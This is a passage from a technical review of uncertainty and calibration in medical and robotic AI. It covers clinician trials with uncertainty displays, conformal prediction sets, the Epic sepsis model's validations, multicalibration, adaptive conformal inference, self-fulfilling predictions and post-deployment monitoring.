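Hauke and colleagues conclude that the specialist model should do the numerical reasoning and give the agent a finished decision. That is sensible for this agent, which did about as well with the flag as a program that escalated every flagged finding. However, the agent never saw a probability of error, the most relevant format for judging the value of calibration. A standard deviation is not such a probability. The model behind the flag calculated a probability of error, but the agent saw only whether it passed a threshold. An agent that can't combine two raw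 scores might still make good use of a calibrated 12% chance of error.

The X-rays all came from one institution, and no clinician took part. GPT-5.1 even wrote the clinical requests that accompanied the images.

### Experiments with pharmacists, doctors and nurses

There is little evidence on how clinicians respond to a stated uncertainty. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found only two studies that tested this. In one, showing the system's certainty improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the system was highly certain. In the other, explanations of uncertain advice helped experts but not non-experts.

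*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 30 pharmacists compared photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected each bottle. Half the pharmacists received plain AI advice, with ticks and crosses for the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line. The other half also saw a histogram of 50 dropout predictions. Each pharmacist did 100 checks with AI help and 100 without. The AI's normal accuracy is 98%, but the researchers chose cases on which it was right 79% of the time so that pharmacists would see enough errors.

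| Situation | Checks per pharmacist | Correct, no AI | Correct, plain advice | Correct, with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drug, AI says accept | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI says reject | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI says accept | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI says reject | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All checks | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

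The no-AI figures are averages over all right or all wrong drugs, from a different set of images.

The histogram slightly lowered overall accuracy compared with plain advice. Based on the third row, Lester and colleagues still describe it as a safeguard against bad advice to approve the wrong drug. That row has only 30 decisions per group, so the difference between 76.7% and 83.3% is 23 correct decisions versus 25.

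A better-supported finding is that the histogram made pharmacists more likely to reject a bottle when the AI advised accepting it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common errors are. Suppose 15 in 1,000 bottles contain the wrong drug and the AI's advice is always right. At the trial's rates, pharmacists with the histogram would catch about 0.6 more wrong drugs per 1,000 bottles than those with plain advice, but would also reject about 50 more correct bottles, or nearly 80 for each extra error caught. Lester and colleagues consider extra checks preferable to giving a patient the wrong medicine, and a quick recheck may well be worth it. But pharmacists might behave differently in a real pharmacy, where far fewer bottles are wrong than the 24% in the trial.

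Pharmacists with the histogram were also 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster than those with plain advice in all four situations. The histogram group was about seven years younger on average, which may explain part of the difference.

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reported eye-tracking results that appear to come from the same trial. Pharmacists looked at the original images for longer when the uncertainty was shown. The researchers treat this as a possible mental burden, but it could also be a benefit, since a designer might want an uncertain prediction to make the pharmacist look at the pills again. The longer viewing time is hard to reconcile with the shorter decision times, although the eye-tracking analysis excluded outliers.

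*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports an experiment in which 28 breast-cancer clinicians classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant with help from an AI system that was 81% accurate. High confidence scores raised trust but led clinicians to rely on the system too much, which lowered their accuracy. Low scores reduced trust and agreement with the system and made diagnosis slower.

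Designers hope for the caution that participants showed at low confidence. Calibration could reduce the overreliance at high confidence, because following a system that reports 95% confidence is reasonable if it is right 95% of the time. The experiment didn't isolate the display's effect. All participants went through the conditions in the same order, from no help to the most detailed display, so practice and fatigue could have affected the results.

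A convincing but wrong risk estimate can change a patient's management even when the doctor has read the image correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, from October 2026, trainee radiologists saw incorrect estimates of breast-cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorized correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations.

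*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that participants were less confident in their decisions when a forecast included its uncertainty. Their confidence had no significant relation to how well they did the task, so the drop was not evidence of worse decisions. Users' confidence is therefore a poor measure of how good a display is.

The wording of an error rate might also matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), researchers had 175 students diagnose a fictitious disease with AI help. They told some students that the AI was 20% wrong, told others that it was 80% correct, and gave the rest no information. They conclude that warning people about errors makes them less likely to pick up the AI's bias.

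### Prediction sets as decision aids

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial with 450 members of the public. Participants named an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identified the emotion in an online comment, or classified a name in a sentence. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the model's top three answers and 50 saw a conformal set. The two kinds of list contained the right answer equally often, but the conformal sets were shorter on average (1.7 to 2.5 answers) and varied in length with the model's uncertainty.

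People were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with top-three lists on all three tasks (59.1% versus 55.4% on the emotion task, for example). Sets did not consistently make people faster. They helped most when they contained a single answer, which is effectively a prediction with a signal of high model confidence. In a follow-up with 150 more people, longer sets with the same coverage lowered accuracy on the emotion task to 56.9%.

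The trial is good evidence that conformal sets are better than fixed-length lists, but it didn't compare sets with a single answer and a calibrated probability. That comparison is important because the model's top answer on the emotion task was right 67.2% of the time, more often than participants who were given a set. Participants couldn't reliably copy the top answer because the display hid the model's ranking and probabilities. The model alone also beat people with sets on the name task, but not on the photographs. The participants were not experts, who would know more that the model doesn't.

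Some systems require the user to choose from the prediction set. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) shows how this can harm people who would have been right on their own. Suppose a doctor working alone gets 700 of 1,000 cases right, and the sets omit the right answer in 100 cases. If she would have got 40 of those 100 right, the system forces 40 new errors. It could still raise her total to 800 by helping with 140 other cases she would have got wrong. The paper's method adjusts the sets to keep the rate of such harm below a chosen limit. In data from two human studies, reducing harm also reduced accuracy.

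Letting people reject the whole set means they aren't forced into an error when it omits the right answer, but they need to know when to reject it. Cresswell and colleagues told participants how often the conformal sets contained the right answer. Participants then chose an answer from the sets 95%, 92% and 99% of the time on the three tasks, close to the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. This suggests that people trusted the sets about the right amount overall, but they may not have rejected the right ones.

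An expert may also misread what a conformal set means. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (2026) compared conformal sets for images of cervical cells with the labels experts gave, and the two matched exactly only about a third of the time. A doctor would often be wrong to assume that a two-answer set means her colleagues would hesitate between those two answers.

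Robots that use KnowNo also present sets of options to people. The method's guarantee assumes that people answer correctly, so it doesn't show how often a busy or distracted supervisor would approve the wrong bowl. The trials with pharmacists and doctors are only a rough guide to this, because a robot's supervisor may have to answer while the scene is changing.

### Explaining a recommendation and its uncertainty

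Clinicians say they want explanations. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 people who work in emergency and intensive care. All of them rated transparency as important, and 79% said that understanding a system's outputs increases their trust. The same share thought that overreliance on AI puts patients at risk.

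Clinicians' stated preferences may not affect their decisions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients each. Depending on the patient, the doctors saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI Clinician's doses, or the AI Clinician's doses with a list of the measurements that had most influenced them. The table shows how far the average dose moved from the dose doctors gave without advice.

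| Information shown | Change in fluid (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Both forms of AI advice significantly affected the dosing of both drugs, while the other doctors' doses did not. Explaining the advice had no measurable additional effect. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to follow the explained advice, so the researchers doubt that such ratings are a good way to test explanations.

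The advice had no confidence range, and Nagendran and colleagues suggest that doctors might follow it more closely if it did. But that would help patients only if the advice were good, and nobody knows the correct doses for these patients. A fairer test of an uncertainty display would use cases with known answers and measure whether doctors follow good advice more often and bad advice less often.

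An explanation can also show which inputs make a model's prediction uncertain. A method called CLUE uses a second, generative model to create a similar input for which the first model's prediction would be certain. Comparing the two inputs shows what caused the uncertainty. For instance, if raising an imprecise blood-test value makes the prediction certain, the doctor could repeat that test. However, the generated input may not describe a medically realistic patient.

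Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, avoid the generative model. Their network compresses a patient's data into a few numbers, which it uses to make its prediction. A decoder then tries to reconstruct the original data from the same numbers. The uncertainty score is

σ(x) = Σⱼ ωⱼ |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ|,

where xⱼ is one of the patient's measurements, x̂ⱼ is its reconstruction, and ωⱼ is the measurement's share of the influence on the prediction. A measurement adds to the score only if the decoder reconstructs it badly and the prediction depends on it. Because the score is a sum, each term shows how much one measurement contributes.

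In one example, the network wrongly predicts lung cancer in a 71-year-old man, with an uncertainty of 0.916. Smoking accounts for 0.48 of this, and sex for another 0.24. An oncologist who saw the breakdown said that doctors needed to know how much the man smoked, not just whether he did.

This response is useful because the hospital learns what to measure. But the method showed only that the decoder reconstructed the answer to the smoking question badly. It was the oncologist who explained that the question was too crude. A crude question could also leave a lot of uncertainty even if the decoder reconstructed its answer perfectly, and this method would miss that uncertainty.

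Wang and colleagues report that the score estimates uncertainty much better than deep ensembles, but it did little or no better than the entropy of the predicted probabilities. On lung cancer, the chance of ranking a wrong prediction as more uncertain than a right one was 0.84 for the new score and 0.81 for entropy, with wide margins of error. On colorectal cancer, it was 0.81 for both. The main reason to use the method is therefore its breakdown by measurement.

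In a test with medical experts, the explanations reportedly raised confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in incorrect ones, compared with uncertainty scores alone.

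## How calibration is lost after deployment

If a hospital starts admitting sicker patients or changes how it treats them, the system may still forecast a 40% chance of getting worse for a group of patients when 60% or 20% of them do. Engineers can't foresee this from the held-out records they use for recalibration, because those records predate the change.

### New hospitals, devices and rooms

The mildest kind of distribution shift is a change in how common the event is. Suppose a sepsis model is calibrated at a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis and is then used at one where 2% do. If septic patients look the same at both hospitals, and patients without sepsis do too, a 30% forecast at the first hospital should be about 10% at the second. The second hospital needs to know only its own sepsis rate to make this correction, which multiplies every patient's odds by the same number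 and so leaves their ranking unchanged.

Correction is harder when the inputs change, as when a new scanner produces blurrier images. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured the effect of such changes by applying 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths to two collections of everyday photographs. The table shows expected calibration error across the distorted sets.

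| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well for mild distortions but much less well for strong ones. Its single parameter is fitted on clean images, so it reduces confidence by the same rule however blurred the picture is. An ensemble's members can disagree more as the images get worse, which lowers the average confidence. Networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones under strong distortion, so the ensemble's advantage probably didn't come from size alone. An ensemble of five networks was enough to get most of the gain.

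Ensembles don't fully solve the problem. On a set of online advertising records, their median error was 0.100, slightly worse than a single network's 0.097, and temperature scaling raised it to 0.113. In another test, the networks classified bacterial DNA, some of it from classes missing from the training data. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

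Conformal prediction also loses its coverage guarantee when deployment data differ from the calibration data. Suppose half the calibration patients are young and half are old, and the prediction sets contain the truth for 98% of the young and 82% of the old. Coverage is 90%. At a hospital where 80% of patients are old, it falls to about 85%. Engineers can restore it by counting each old calibration patient as 1.6 patients and each young one as 0.4 when they choose the threshold. But 100 calibration cases then carry about as much information as 74 equally weighted ones, and the correction works only if age is the only thing that differs. If the new hospital also treats old patients differently, the weights won't correct for that.

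Some shifts also reduce the model's accuracy. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, cite a review in which most radiology algorithms performed at least somewhat worse on outside data. They also describe classifiers that raised far too many false alarms on X-rays of children's wrists, where normal growth plates look different from adult bone. Recalibration would lower such a classifier's confidence but would not make it better at finding fractures. A check for unfamiliar patients, like the one in COMPOSER, could keep it from giving a result in these cases.

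### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm built into a commercial hospital records system, is a well-known example of a model that performed worse than expected after deployment. Epic Systems released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, a team led by Andrew Wong published an external validation. Independent testing showed that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alarms were correct, according to Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025) in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*.

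Those two figures describe an alarm at one threshold and don't compare a stated risk with an observed rate, so they aren't evidence of poor calibration. They could come from a model like forecast C in the ward example, which ranked patients well and needed only new labels. But the Epic model ranked patients badly. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found a 65% chance that a patient with sepsis scored higher than one without, while Epic had reported a range of 76% to 83%. Results ranged from 47% to 83% across validations, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

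In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which it trains on each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. For comparison, they set the alarm at each site to the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases there.

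| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Discrimination | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the alarm sounds | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The old version, running silently on the same patients, had a discrimination of 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alarms were correct. The new version clearly ranks patients better. Part of the difference between sites probably comes from the patients. Half the visits to MetroHealth lasted less than about five hours, and a model can easily rank a septic patient above someone with a minor complaint.

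At MetroHealth, only 20% of patients whose score reached 35 developed sepsis. The scores run from 0 to 100, so staff might mistake them for percentages. Early treatment may have prevented some cases, but a gap this large suggests that the score, read as a percentage, overstates the risk there. Hospitals also can't safely reuse each other's thresholds. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

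According to Epic, more than 100 organisations still used the original model as of August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one.

### Groups hidden in an average

A model can stop being useful for some patients while staying perfectly calibrated overall. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% risk of deterioration, but 800 of them have a true risk of 15% and 200 have a true risk of 40%. Then 120 + 80 = 200 patients are expected to deteriorate, which matches the forecast. A hospital that treats anyone above 25% will treat none of them, including the 200 whose true risk is 40%. This mismatch may exist from the first day or develop later, for example when a hospital opens a transplant ward and its new patients get the same forecasts as everyone else.

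Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a stricter requirement. The engineer lists groups of patients, which may overlap, such as women, people over 70 and people with kidney disease. For every group G and every forecast v, the model must satisfy

| average of (Y − v) among members of G who received forecast v | ≤ tolerance,

where Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correction algorithm looks for a group and a forecast that break this rule, moves the forecast for those patients to the observed rate, and repeats. In the example, it would raise the 200 patients to 40%, which lowers the average Brier score by 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008. It would then lower the other 800 to 15%, for a further 0.002. Each step reduces the squared error by at least a fixed amount, so the process has to end.

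The method needs a lot of data. Estimating a rate near 20% to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 patients. If a group makes up 2% of a hospital's patients and a tenth of its members get forecasts near 20%, only one patient in 500 is useful for that check, so the hospital needs about 125,000 records. The rarest group determines how much data the hospital needs. Adding more groups raises the requirement only slowly, because the same patients can count towards several groups.

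Multicalibration also protects only groups that the records can identify. If the 200 high-risk patients share a gene that nobody tested for, no algorithm can separate them.

Hospitals often check a model's performance across patient groups in a way that would miss miscalibration within a group. Wong and colleagues audited the new Epic model for fairness by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and reported each group's sepsis rate, typical scores and discrimination. If every score for one group were half as high as it should be, discrimination within that group would be unchanged, but an alarm threshold shared by all groups would miss many more of that group's cases. A reliability curve for each group would show the miscalibration.

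### Feedback from the agent's own actions

A robot can cause its own distribution shift, because its actions determine what it observes next. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Firoozi, Tucker and colleagues, 2023) lists this shift from closed-loop deployment as an open problem for robots that use large pretrained models.

Suppose engineers calibrate a robot arm's 90% prediction intervals on its usual path, where they miss 10% of the time. After a miss, the arm is slightly off the path and its camera has an unfamiliar view, so the next interval misses half the time. If that interval doesn't miss, the arm returns to the path. In the long run, the arm spends a sixth of its steps off the path, and its intervals miss 17% of the time.

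Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, corrects the intervals during use. It is a general form of the rule that widened a robot's safety radius whenever a pedestrian ended up outside it. At each step t, the method builds an interval with a working error rate αₜ, sees whether it contained the outcome, and updates

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target error rate, errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. This γ is unrelated to the discount factor. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 4.5 percentage points, which widens the next interval. Each success raises it by half a point.

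The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over T steps, the number of misses equals αT + (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/γ, where αₜ₊₁ is evaluated at t = T. If the working rate falls to zero or below, the method outputs an interval that contains every possible value and so can't miss. The working rate therefore never falls below −4.5%. If it starts at 10%, the number of misses can exceed 10% of the robot's steps by at most 2.9, whatever happens around it. The argument doesn't require exchangeability, so it still holds when the robot's own actions cause the shift.

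But the guarantee allows misses to cluster. Suppose a robot waits in a corridor where people stand still, and even very narrow intervals contain their positions for 170 steps, so the working error rate climbs from 10% to 95%. If the people then start to walk, the robot could miss 22 times in a row before its intervals become wide enough. It would then have missed 22 times in 192 steps, or 11%, which is close to the intended rate. But all the misses would have happened while people were moving, when the robot most needed its safety margin.

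A designer can prevent this by capping the working rate at 10%. The limit on total misses still holds, and the longest possible run of misses in this example falls from 22 to three, but the intervals stay wide in the empty corridor. A larger γ also shortens the runs but makes the intervals jump in size.

The method requires each outcome soon after the prediction. A robot learns within a second where a pedestrian went, but a hospital may wait days to learn whether a patient develops sepsis. If doctors treat the patient in the meantime, the hospital never learns what would have happened without treatment.

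### Predictions that change care

Researchers call a prediction performative if making it changes the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a distribution shift caused by deploying the model. The effect can hide serious harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an example of radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer.

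A hospital wants to spare some patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it decides to treat only those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients who benefited from it.

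Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, with these survival rates:

| | Forecast | Survival when everyone was treated | Survival under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Twenty more patients die within six months, but the model's discrimination rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes now differ more. A hospital that monitored only discrimination would conclude that its model had improved.

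To interpret a change in discrimination, the hospital has to know how it treated patients before deployment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out every case for a model that divides patients into two groups, in a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one.

| Earlier practice | Patients treated under the model | If discrimination rises | If discrimination falls |
|---|---|---|---|
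| Treat everyone | Those with a good forecast | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Those with a good forecast | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The last row includes the result people usually hope for from a risk model, which is that doctors start treating high-risk patients and the treatment works. Those patients' outcomes then move closer to everyone else's, so the model appears to get worse, but withdrawing it for that reason would hurt patients.

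The first Epic model may therefore have done badly in tests because its alarms were saving people, and van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that their result affects how the 2021 validation should be read. But this is unlikely to explain most of the gap between versions. In the 2026 comparison, the new model triggered the alarms while the old one ran silently, so successful treatment should have lowered the new model's measured discrimination more, yet the new model did better at every site.

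In the radiotherapy example, the harm shows up as miscalibration, since only 20% of patients with a 40% forecast survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result. If a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, its forecast for each group equals the group's outcome rate under both the old treatment and the new one. The two rates are therefore equal, so either the group's treatment didn't change or the change didn't affect the outcome rate. The researchers conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions.

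The proof is sound for the two-group setting, but the conclusion is too strong. The theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts, and a model may be useful for its effect on something else. In the radiotherapy example, patients with slow-growing tumours survive equally often with and without treatment. If the hospital used the same model to withdraw radiotherapy from these patients only, survival in the two groups would stay at 60% and 40%. The model would be calibrated before and after, and 100 patients would avoid the side effects of radiotherapy.

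The theorem's guarantee that nothing changed also fails when there are more than two kinds of patient. Suppose a model gives many patients a 40% chance of survival and the hospital changes their treatment. If survival rises by 10 percentage points for half of them and falls by 10 points for the rest, the forecast remains calibrated even though half the patients are worse off. A calibration check can also miss a benefit as small as the one estimated for COMPOSER's alert.

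van Amsterdam and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is simple. Their evidence is mathematical, with simulations in which harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 in discrimination under ordinary treatment effects. They don't estimate how often this happens in hospitals. But the conditions for it exist. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that refuses a form of artificial lung support to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%, which might exclude patients who have had a stem-cell transplant. If the technology then improved enough to save them, the hospital would never find out, because it would have no treated patients to learn from.

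The hospital also cannot tell from its records whether the refusal mattered. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. When a patient dies after doctors withdraw treatment, the record doesn't show whether the patient would have lived with continued treatment or died a week later.

Recalibration can lead to worse decisions when it ignores the effect of treatment. Suppose a hospital treats patients whose predicted risk of deterioration is above 30%. The model correctly predicts a 40% risk for one group, and treatment lowers it to 25%. An engineer sees that only 25% of these patients deteriorated and recalibrates the model to predict 25%. The group is now below the threshold and gets no treatment, so its risk goes back to 40%. The original forecast correctly gave the risk without treatment, which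 doctors needed to decide whom to treat.

The better remedy is to predict the outcome under each possible treatment. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) points out that most prediction models learn from data that include patients who had already received the treatment in question. If doctors always act fast when blood pressure collapses, the records may show that such patients do well, and an ordinary model will classify them as low-risk. A model that predicts outcomes both with and without treatment avoids this error, but it needs a large trial or records with no confounding, and the earlier sepsis studies showed how hard such records are to obtain.

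*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes the easier approach of giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. Those patients are informative but probably unusual, since a doctor who overrides a forecast may have seen a reason for hope that isn't in the record.

Researchers can also test directly whether predictions are changing outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes an algorithm that intervenes on a set number of cases and returns a yes-or-no answer. The paper suggests repeating the test, because the answer may change over time. To find out whether a model helps patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, then compares outcomes between the two groups' patients.

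### Monitoring and recalibration in use

A hospital or robot operator can detect drift only after enough events have occurred. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 cases a 1% risk, so about 10 events are expected. If the operator investigates when there are 16 or more, the chance of a false alarm is about 5%, and the chance of detecting that the true risk has doubled is about 84%. Detecting a smaller rise, from 1% to 1.2%, with similar reliability takes about 16,000 cases.

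For an event with a risk of 1 in 1,000, such as a robot collision, the operator needs 10,000 cases to notice that the risk has doubled. A household robot that does 20 tasks a day would take 500 days to reach that number. A fleet of 100 robots would take five days, but the pooled rate could hide one home where the robot is dangerous.

Frequent checks produce false alarms. If an operator tests a new batch of cases every month and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. A stricter limit for each check reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real drift. Monitoring the inputs gives an earlier warning, because the operator can detect a change in the average age of patients or the brightness of camera images before outcomes are known. However, such a change doesn't show whether the forecasts have become wrong.

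When a check finds miscalibration, the operator should look for the cause before correcting the probabilities. If a laboratory has started reporting a blood test in different units, the operator should convert the units. Recalibration would correct the average forecast, but every patient's result would still enter the model in the wrong units. If patients are doing better than forecast because staff respond to the alarm, the forecasts may need no correction. To tell these cases apart, a hospital has to record what treatment followed each prediction and what happened to the patient. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels after hospitals switched to the new Epic model. This suggests that the alarms did not prevent many cases, which makes the model's scores easier to interpret. It doesn't show whether earlier treatment saved lives among patients who did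 develop sepsis.

Official guidance has concentrated on predictive performance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guiding principles on machine learning in medical devices in 2021 and on planned changes to such devices in 2023. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, both call for monitoring after deployment, and a manufacturer can describe certain future updates during the initial approval and then make them without a new approval for each one. This makes regular recalibration practical. The European Medicines Agency's reflection paper on AI, which concerns medicines rather than devices, also recommends planned monitoring of predictive performance. These documents offer principles and recommendations but set no binding limits on calibration error.

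van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that such monitoring is not enough, and the radiotherapy example supports them. A manufacturer that reported only discrimination would show an improvement while more patients died. Adding calibration would expose that model, but it would also raise an alarm about a model whose warnings led to successful treatment. A regulator could tell the two apart only if it also required data on how treatment and survival had changed.
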